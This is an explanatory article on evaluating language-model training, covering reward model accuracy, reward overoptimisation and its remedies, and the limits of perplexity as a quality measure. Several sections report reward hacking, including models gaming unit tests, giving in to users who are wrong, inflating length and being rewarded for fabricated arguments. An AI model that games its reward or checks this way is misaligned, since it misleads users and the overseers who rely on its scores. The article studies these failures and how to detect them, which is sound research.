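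In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to compare two uses of reward models, best-of-n sampling and PPO training. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn stood in for the true human judgement, and the other nine served as imperfect proxies. They then measured what share of the possible improvement a language model achieved when it was optimised for a proxy instead of the true judgement. The proxy's accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, which they ran without the usual KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

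They also worked out what accuracy implies under regressional Goodhart, where the score is true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed. The share of a score gain that is real then depends only on accuracy a, and their formula simplifies to sin²(π(a − 0.5)). If a reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly, half of any score gain is real, and if it orders two thirds correctly, a quarter is. These accuracies are measured against true quality, so a figure from noisy votes can't go straight into the formula. The actual reward models didn't all follow this curve. With some pairings, true quality fell as selection became stronger, which independent noise of this kind can't cause.

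#### The spread of the scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues studied the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses the language model is likely to produce. If those scores are nearly equal, training improves the language model very slowly. They proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth.

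Razin and colleagues used one reward model in place of human judgement and treated its scores as true quality. They made a perfectly accurate copy of it whose scores were closer together, and trained five ordinary reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the starting model's responses correctly. Training with the perfect copy raised true quality more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. After one round of training, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the starting model's own responses. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation is partly due to the artificial perfect copy. With longer training, the gains from an inaccurate reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse.

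The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so a reward model may work well for one language model and poorly for another. This may partly explain the plateau that Malik and colleagues found. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

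Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before choosing the preferred response. They compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). They then used each as the source of reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's average performance on tests of science, programming, instruction-following and general conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

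The two judges differed in how often they made the correct choice for the wrong reasons. When someone describes a bad day, for example, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices were made for the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A language model trained against such a judge can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

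Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues compared, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained models' average results. The share of choices that were right for the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95. However, this comparison seems to include only seven reward models, all with accuracies between about 73% and 76%. With seven cases, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9, which includes the 0.77 from Frick and colleagues. The 0.95 is promising, but Lai and colleagues trained several of the seven reward models, some specifically to give the right reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote most of the reference explanations and graded against them.

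These studies disagree less than their correlations suggest. Accuracy separates bad reward models from decent ones, and it predicts results well when the reward model is only used to pick among existing responses. It does not predict well which of several decent reward models will work best in reinforcement learning, where the result also depends on the spread of the scores, the origin of the reward model and what its scores are based on.

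### What a higher reward score shows

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on new examples and uses a reward model only to measure the result. The main difficulty is that the old and new versions are close in quality. If people prefer the new version on 55% of prompts, and the reward model matches single votes 66% of the time with errors that favor neither version, it will score the new version higher on only 51.6% of prompts. A small bias can easily outweigh that 1.6-point margin over 50%. If the reward model picks the longer answer 5 percentage points too often and the new version's answers are always longer, the bias is about three times as large as the margin. An accuracy figure from a public benchmark can't reveal such a bias, because it comes from pairs of answers by other models. The developer needs human votes on pairs that contain one answer from each version.

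When a reward model selects the responses for best-of-n or DPO, some increase in its score is expected. How much of that increase reflects better responses depends mostly on how well the reward model distinguishes between responses from that particular starting model. The nine Arena results are the most direct evidence because real users judged the responses. These results make an improvement plausible but far from certain.

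After reinforcement learning, a higher score from the same reward model mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The size of the increase isn't a reliable guide to quality either. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, again on a common scale. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on the original RewardBench, gave the most widely spread scores. It produced the largest increase in its own reward but not in true quality, so choosing among the four training runs by reward increase would have meant picking the wrong one.

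## How a reward score changes meaning when a model is trained to raise it

Training a language model to raise a reward score favours responses that the reward model overrates, so the score rises more than quality does. With enough training, quality can stall or fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### Why selection favours errors

As in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, suppose a score S is true quality Q plus an independent error Z. The highest-scoring of several responses then tends to have a favourable error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact split when Q and Z are both normally distributed:

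expected Q given S = mean of Q + (S − mean of S) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

In best-of-n, the highest of n normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean when n = 16, and 3.24 when n = 1,000. In the table, quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2 and half of any gain in the score is error.

| n | KL divergence | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gap | Gain in quality with a rare large error |
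|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

As selection for a high reward score gets stronger, the gap between score and quality keeps growing. If the score's errors are normally distributed, quality also keeps rising, but by less than the score.

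In the last column, the reward model also enormously overrates one response in 1,000, perhaps because it contains a stock phrase. These responses are always of average quality. The chance of drawing at least one is about 10% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000, and any overrated response that is drawn gets the highest score. Quality therefore peaks at a little over 100 samples and then falls back to where it started. This flaw would barely change the reward model's accuracy on random pairs, since only about one pair in 500 contains an overrated response.

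We should expect such flaws when a single number stands for everything people care about. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same reward, and that training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. They extend the argument to model judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests.

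The KL column comes from a short formula. Let u be the share of possible responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n makes that response n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The divergence grows very slowly, and even 60,000 samples per prompt give only about 10 nats.

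### What human raters saw

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on labellers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train models to raise its score, with KL penalties of different strengths. The resulting models ranged from barely changed to a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the starting model. Labellers compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written.

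Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the labellers' preference fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with their choices. One overoptimised model wrote plainly bad summaries. It summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", and most of its other summaries used the same odd vocabulary and ended with a plea for help.

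Moderate optimisation still improved the summaries. Labellers preferred the best final model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length.

Training also reduced the reliability of metrics it didn't use. The word-overlap score ROUGE agreed with labellers on 57% of pairs of summaries from models without RLHF, but on only about 50% of pairs from the RLHF model, which is chance. On the RLHF model's pairs, the log probability of a summary under a language model, from which perplexity is calculated, also agreed with labellers no more often than chance, while the reward model agreed with them 62% of the time. A metric's agreement with people before training is therefore weak evidence of its agreement afterwards, even if the model wasn't trained to improve it.

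The experiment used one narrow task and models that are small by today's standards, so the position of its peak won't carry over to a current chatbot. Frick and colleagues used human votes in Arena to test milder optimisation on newer models. After one round of DPO, five of the nine models improved and none detectably declined.

### Measuring the curve with a synthetic judge

Human labels cost too much to trace such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model, at almost no cost.

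They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With R as the gain in the gold score, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. They attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

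For best-of-n, true quality peaks where the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). If, for example, α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 samples. The gain there is 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6. It falls to 0.57 at 1,000 samples and 0.40 at 60,000, and would reach zero at d = 4. For any α and β, the gain reaches zero at twice the value of d at the peak.

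For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.48, which corresponds to 20 nats, and the gain there is 0.90. The gain is still 0.83 at 40 nats and disappears at about 148 nats. Because the curve is flat near its top, stopping somewhat late loses little of the gain, though continuing unchecked can erase it. The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

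Larger proxies had a smaller β, so a model could be optimised further against them. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer shouldn't compare the two methods by KL divergence. The proxy score is a better basis for comparison. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that people judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be about equally good when their average rewards were equal.

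The weak point of this design is that the gold model's scores are treated as correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out every case where labellers approve of something they shouldn't. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that reward models tend to resemble one another, which may make the synthetic setting unrepresentative.

#### The effect of more preference data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, using newer models. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters. Its proxies are built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

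If quality is normally distributed among the original model's responses, a model that diverges from the original by K nats can't raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations. This explains why gains follow the square root of the divergence. For best-of-1,000 sampling, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and a perfect reward model would achieve a gain of 3.24.

M comparisons impose a similar ceiling, which grows with the square root of log M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter, even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. The divergence a developer can safely allow should grow with log M, so a hundred times more data adds about 4.6 nats. A curve in √(log M) fitted the measured peaks closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy, but a curve in log M fitted that proxy almost as well. Aouad and colleagues used no human raters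 and only selected or reweighted existing responses, so they have not shown that the rule holds for real training.

#### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, which had half the prediction error of a quadratic in the divergence. A correction for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. In these methods, the errors come from the comparisons and from what the language model infers from them.

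### When staying close to the original model protects quality

The usual defence in RLHF is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The reasoning is that the reward model is most accurate on responses like those it learned from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors aren't especially rare.

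Suppose one response in a million gets an absurd reward of 10,000. If training makes it a thousand times as likely, it appears once in 1,000 responses. The average reward rises by about 10, but average quality hasn't changed. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006 nats, because the other 999 responses haven't changed. With a heavy-tailed reward, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high average reward, an arbitrarily small divergence and no gain in quality.

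Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises quality without limit. They examined two open reward models to see which case applies. On responses from Llama 2, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha looked approximately normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but a model that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would diverge by more than 13 nats and raise its average reward by only about 0.02.

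This makes the extreme failure unlikely for those two models. Independence is the less plausible assumption, as Kwa and colleagues admit, because an error that grows with length or confident tone isn't independent of quality. The curves reported by Gao and colleagues also turn down with no sign of heavy tails.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with true quality on the original model's behaviour, and doesn't assume independence. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves true quality below the original level. One of its simulations controls a few self-driving cars in traffic and rewards average speed, which normally goes with shorter journey times. After optimisation, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which raised average speed but left drivers on the ramps stuck indefinitely.

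Their theorem gives a minimum for the true gain. With both gains in standard deviations under the original model,

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The χ² divergence takes the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averages it over the new model's responses and subtracts 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² penalises very large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than KL does.

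The theorem guarantees little in practice. For best-of-n sampling on a single prompt with normally distributed scores, the χ² divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. At n = 4 this is 1.29, with a square root of 1.13, and the score rises by 1.03 standard deviations. With a correlation of r = 0.6, the guaranteed gain in quality is (1.03 − 0.8 × 1.13)/0.6 ≈ 0.2. At n = 8 the result is slightly negative, so quality might have fallen. With a correlation of 0.9, which is higher than most reward models could reach, the theorem still guarantees a gain at n = 32 but not at n = 64. Correlation measured before training can therefore rule out harm only for quite mild optimisation, though quality may well keep improving beyond that point.

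Laidlaw and colleagues also ran RLHF with a larger reward model standing in for true quality. The original model scored 16.4 on this measure. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with a χ² penalty to 16.9. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results with penalties use the penalty strength that gave the highest true score in each case, which a developer without access to true quality can't identify.

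### How well the remedies work

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model from its starting point, but it doesn't seem to make the model better for a given amount of movement. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, runs that reached the same divergence had the same gold score with or without a penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

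A developer can instead have people compare saved versions of the model with the original, and stop training when their preference for the newer versions no longer rises. This catches any decline that raters can recognise, even if no automatic score would flag it. Raters can still miss errors, such as the persuasive wrong answers that evaluators accepted in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. Testing ten versions with 783 comparisons each takes nearly 8,000 comparisons, but testing fewer versions is usually enough because quality changes slowly near the peak. The chosen version's lead may be partly due to chance, so the final estimate needs fresh comparisons.

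Developers can also use human labels to train a new reward model partway through a run. If the run covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. In the example above, four stages would raise the gain at the old peak from 0.90 to 2.14. Gao and colleagues derived the extra gain from their curve under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

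An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores by averaging them or using a more pessimistic rule. This helps only with errors that the models don't share. Suppose quality and error again have a variance of 1 each. If four reward models have independent errors, averaging cuts the error variance to 0.25, and 80% of a score gain is real instead of 50%. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, only 62% is real, and adding more models can't raise the share above 67%. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. The title of the Eisenstein paper includes the qualification that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

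Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared several defences on known exploits. Their own method first trains a "Hacker", a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. Alongside it they train an "Auditor", a classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates whether a response is genuinely good or an exploit. The Hacker also earns reward for escaping detection, so the two improve against each other. In the RLHF run that follows, the Auditor's estimate scales down the reward of suspicious responses. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

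| Training | Gives in to a user who is wrong | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Games the unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| PPO with ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty undid 25% to 41% of the damage from plain PPO, depending on the exploit, and the ensemble undid 31% to 61%, but both made the model considerably less helpful. The Auditor undid 73% to 93% with almost no loss of helpfulness, yet the model still gamed unit tests nearly five times as often as before RLHF. Beigi and colleagues suggest that methods based on disagreement between reward models do poorly here because the reward models share the biases of their training data.

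All these figures come from automatic measures, and GPT-4 was used to classify what counted as gaming the tests. The researchers also knew in advance which exploits to measure. The Auditor stays fixed during the RLHF run, so an exploit the Hacker never found might get past it. Some protection seems to carry over, since an Auditor trained on one of the three exploits also helped suppress the other two.

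### Same, related or independent reward model

A developer can also keep one reward model out of training and use it only for the final comparison. The gold model of Gao and colleagues served this purpose and revealed declines that did not show up in the training reward. A held-out model detects less when its errors resemble those of the reward model used in training.

Suppose training raises the score from the reward model it uses by 2 points, 1 from better quality and 1 from the reward model's error. A second reward model has errors of the same size, and their correlation with the first model's errors is ρ. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the second model's score rises by 1 + ρ points, 1 from quality and ρ from error.

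| Reward model used for the comparison | Correlation of errors (ρ) | Gain it shows | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A related one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| An independent one | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A higher score from the reward model used in training can't establish that quality rose. Normally the developer could discount the gain by a known fraction, but once quality has peaked, further optimisation raises the score while quality falls. This risk depends partly on the amount of optimisation. Best-of-4 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of four responses, very probably improved the output if the reward model was decent, whereas a long reinforcement-learning run with a small set of preference data may have made it worse.

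A related reward model, such as one trained on the same comparisons or built on the same base model, normally overstates the gain. Shared errors would raise its score, so its result is more useful when it shows no improvement. If the training reward rose sharply but the related model's score did not, quality has probably not improved, unless the related model happens to underrate the new style.

An independent reward model gives much better evidence of a real gain, but full independence is rare. Different companies' reward models may all have learned from people who favour long and confident answers, so training that exploits this preference can raise the score from any of them. A held-out model also loses its independence once the developer uses it to choose between training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the larger reward model they used as a stand-in for true quality could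 be exploited with enough optimisation.

The developer can estimate ρ only by having people judge the trained model's own responses. If people prefer the new version about as often as the held-out score predicts, the held-out score's errors probably have little in common with the errors that training exploited. This check covers only one training method at one strength, so a longer run against the same reward model needs a new check.

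## What perplexity measures and when it misleads

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of m tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m),

where pᵢ is the probability that the scoring model gives to token i, given the tokens before it. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. Their product is 1/128, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or 3.36. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen evenly among 3.36 tokens. If the text then repeats itself for four more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its perplexity falls to 1.93, although it is now worse.

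### Human text and generated text

Papers use "perplexity" for two measurements. Held-out perplexity measures how well each version of the model predicts the same human-written text, which neither version saw in training. Generated-text perplexity measures how well a single scoring model predicts the text that each version writes.

| Measurement | What a fall can mean | What a rise can mean |
|---|---|---|
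| Held-out human text, scored by each version | The new version predicts this kind of text better | Damage, or a move towards a different style |
| Generated text, scored by one fixed model | Cleaner text, or text that is longer, blander or more repetitive | Broken text, or text that is more original |

The perplexity of generated text is harder to interpret than that of human text because two things can change it. When a model q scores text by human writers h, the log perplexity averages H(h) + KL(h‖q) per token, where the entropy H measures how varied the text is. H(h) doesn't depend on the model, so any difference between two versions of the model comes from how well each fits human text. When a scoring model p scores text generated by q, the average is H(q) + KL(q‖p), and updating q can change both terms. If q's output becomes less varied and also moves away from what p would generate,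 the two changes can cancel out and leave the perplexity the same.

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on text written by earlier models and used perplexity only to check that the results stayed within a reasonable range. They didn't treat a lower value as better by default, because coherent text can have a high perplexity if it is unusual or creative.

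### Length, repetition and punctuation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated highly. If perplexity measured quality, these passages should have had similar values, but the values varied with length. Most passages under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, longer ones scored lower, and the values became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

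Longer texts have lower perplexity partly because earlier sentences make later ones easier to predict. Scored separately, two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188. Pooling those token probabilities would give about 107, but when GPT-2 scored the sentences as one text, the perplexity was 61. An update that makes answers longer can therefore lower perplexity without improving the writing. RLHF often makes answers longer, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' experiments.

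To test how repetition affects perplexity, Wang, Deng and colleagues copied the last few tokens of each passage onto its end. One extra copy of the last ten tokens cut the average perplexity from 412 to 36 and raised it for only 2.4% of passages. With twelve extra copies, the average was 4.8 and perplexity rose for none of the passages. Newer models are probably at least as good at predicting a repeated phrase, so repetition probably still makes perplexity misleadingly low.

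Repeating only the last token lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 235, but raised perplexity for 70% of the passages. A few passages with very high values dominated the average, as the standard deviation of 3,546 suggests. It is safer to add up the log probabilities of all tokens in the sample and calculate one perplexity from the total. If two texts of ten tokens each have perplexities of 10 and 1,000, the average is 505, but the pooled value is 100.

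Removing just the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280 on a slightly different set of passages, though a few extreme values probably influenced this average too. A final full stop is usually easy to predict, so removing it takes a highly probable token out of the calculation. An update that makes a model write bullet points without full stops could raise perplexity in the same way.

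### Text can be too probable

Two older studies examined whether people like highly probable text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation produced bland, repetitive text, and that human writing was much less probable. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang et al., 2020) found that people's ratings rose with a text's probability up to a point and then fell.

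Both studies used models of GPT-2's generation, and the point at which ratings start to fall may differ for current chat models. Still, the perplexity of good human answers to the same prompts, under the same scoring model, is clearly a better reference than the lowest possible value. Values far below it suggest repetition or stock phrases, and values far above it suggest broken text. Between these extremes, perplexity may be a poor guide to quality, as with the RLHF summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, where log probability matched labellers' choices no better than chance.

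### Whether detoxification harmed the writing

Detoxification changes a model, or the way it picks tokens, so that it produces fewer insults and threats. Researchers usually measure the benefit with a toxicity classifier and use perplexity to check that the writing hasn't got worse. Many tests start from prompts that are likely to lead to toxic text. An ordinary language model gives toxic words a high probability after such a prompt, so a harmless continuation can have a high perplexity because the detoxification worked.

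Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022) ran into this problem in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*. Unmodified GPT-2 had a perplexity of 59, a rival method called DExperts had 96, and their own method had 160. They report that their perplexity is 109% higher than that of DExperts, but these averages make it 67% higher. The 109% appears to be the increase over GPT-2 on a subset of the outputs. Judged on perplexity alone, DExperts did much less damage than their method.

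Kwak and colleagues recruited 45 people online, who disagreed with the perplexity ranking. They rated text from Kwak and colleagues' method as more grammatical and more fluent overall than text from DExperts, and about equally coherent, so perplexity ranked the two methods wrongly for fluency. The ratings don't show whether detoxification harmed the writing, because the raters compared only detoxified models and did not rate unmodified GPT-2. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that their model may produce incoherent text to avoid toxicity, making it somewhat less fluent than the original.

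#### Current practice

More recent papers tend to report a second score beside perplexity. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, steer a model by shifting the activity of selected components while it generates text. They calculate perplexity with the base language model and have GPT-4o-mini grade fluency on a three-point scale that runs from 0 to 2. These are their results on one dataset for an earlier steering method, which they use as a baseline:

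| Model | Perplexity before | After steering | Judge's fluency grade before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 13.0 | 19.4 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.4 | 10.9 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| Qwen-7B | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.2 | 12.3 | 1.59 | 1.28 |

LLaMA's perplexity rose by half, but the judge's grade for its writing hardly changed. Qwen's perplexity rose by only 3%, while its grade fell by more than a quarter. The figures are noisy because each is an average over two halves of the data, but a developer who relied on perplexity would have worried about the only model whose grade hardly changed.

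The judge could be wrong too, so Wang, Chen and colleagues also had two people grade 60 outputs from LLaMA without knowing which method had produced them. Average fluency was 1.89 for the original model, 1.75 for the earlier steering method and 1.79 for the new one. The new method therefore lowered fluency by 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the earlier method. On the three datasets these outputs came from, however, the new method's average perplexity was within 3% of the original model's, and the judge's average grade was practically the same. The sample of human grades is too small to show whether the decline of 0.10 is real.

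Papers use the word "fluency" for different measures. In *CausalDetox* it means a grade from a model judge, while in other papers it means perplexity. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity and "Fluency" in separate columns, with fluency values between 4.2 and 5.6. Judging by those values, this is probably the fluency measure used in model-editing research, which is the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in a text. That entropy falls when a text repeats itself, but it can't detect ungrammatical text that never repeats. Perplexity and "Fluency" can also move in opposite directions. After supervised safety fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B, perplexity improved slightly, from 9.67 to 9.53, while "Fluency" worsened from 5.59 to 5.20.

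### The choice of scoring model

A scoring model gives higher probabilities to text like its own training data. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, measured this effect by scoring continuations from four unmodified models twice, first with a larger model from each model's own family and then with Qwen3-14B for all four.

| Model that wrote the text | Perplexity under a larger model of its own family | Perplexity under Qwen3-14B |
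|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.36 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.54 | 4.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.13 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.28 | 4.09 |

When Qwen3-14B scored the texts, Qwen's text went from the worst of the four to the best, and Gemma's went from the best to the worst. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that researchers should use a scoring model from the same family, and that Llama really is more fluent than Qwen. Using a scoring model from the same family is reasonable for before-and-after comparisons of one model. But the same-family scores don't show that Llama is more fluent than Qwen, because each score comes from a different scoring model. By the same reasoning, GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, would be more fluent than Qwen3-4B, which is hard to believe.

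Perplexity depends partly on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same sentence the same total probability, with a negative natural logarithm of 50. If one tokeniser splits the sentence into 20 tokens, the perplexity is exp(50/20) = 12.2. If the other splits it into 25, the perplexity is exp(50/25) = 7.4. Dividing by the number of characters instead puts the two models' scores for the same text on a common scale. If the sentence has 100 characters, both models score 0.72 bits per character. This doesn't stop a scoring model from giving better scores to text from models in its own family.

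Sampling settings can change perplexity more than the intervention does. Temperature controls how random token choice is, and low values make a model pick the most probable token nearly every time. When Saglam and Kalogerias sampled from unmodified GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.1, its perplexity rose from 4.13 to 7.66. At 0.1, their detoxification method raised perplexity from 4.13 to only 5.53.

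### Why preference training can raise held-out perplexity

RLHF and DPO raise the probability of responses that people prefer, so other responses must become less probable. Held-out human text contains many of those other responses, so its perplexity can rise even if every change in the model's output is an improvement.

Suppose human writers begin half of their replies with a direct answer and half with a digression. The original model reproduces this split, so its perplexity for this one choice is 2. Readers prefer the direct answer, and preference training raises its probability to 95%. On the same human text, the average negative log probability is now 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.52, which makes the perplexity 4.6. The model now predicts the human replies less accurately, but readers get the opening they prefer 95% of the time instead of 50%.

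If the original model scores the trained model's output in this example, it still gives each opening a probability of 0.5, so the perplexity of the generated text stays at 2. The output has lost most of its variety, which lowers the perplexity, but it has also moved away from the original model, which raises it. In the formula for generated text, these two effects cancel exactly. A developer who saw only this score would conclude that nothing had changed.

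Some increase in held-out perplexity is normal after preference training, because pretraining makes human text more probable and later training for a different goal usually undoes a little of that. Duan and colleagues found that DPO against toxic text raised perplexity by 3% to 10% on three models and lowered it by 4% on a fourth, while toxicity fell on all four. They don't specify in the results table which text they scored, but it was probably a fixed set, because a method in which the model checks its own output for harm nearly halved Qwen3-8B's toxicity score without affecting perplexity. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, since the comparison includes no human ratings of the outputs.

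The same increase could also come from real damage, such as lost knowledge or worse grammar. The developer can check by calculating held-out perplexity separately for different kinds of text. If it rises on rambling forum posts but not on well-written answers of the kind the model should give, the likely cause is a change of style. A rise on all kinds of text, including plain factual prose, is more worrying. Format can also mislead, because a model trained on conversations may predict ordinary documents poorly when they lack the usual conversation markers.

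### When perplexity is useful

Perplexity is good at detecting broken text. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and steering settings on one dataset. The three combinations whose fluency the judge graded below 1 also had the three highest perplexities. Someone who looked only at toxicity would have chosen the worst of these, a Mistral-7B setting where stronger steering cut the toxicity score from 0.29 to 0.05 but raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8 and lowered the fluency grade from 1.79 to 0.30.

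No single perplexity threshold works for every model. In one setting for LLaMA and another for Vicuna, perplexity rose by more than 60% over the unsteered model, to about 21 or 22. LLaMA's fluency grade fell from 1.47 to 0.79, but Vicuna's fell only from 1.78 to 1.58. A sharp rise is therefore a reason to read the outputs before rejecting the change. A change can also make the text worse without raising perplexity, because repetition lowers perplexity.

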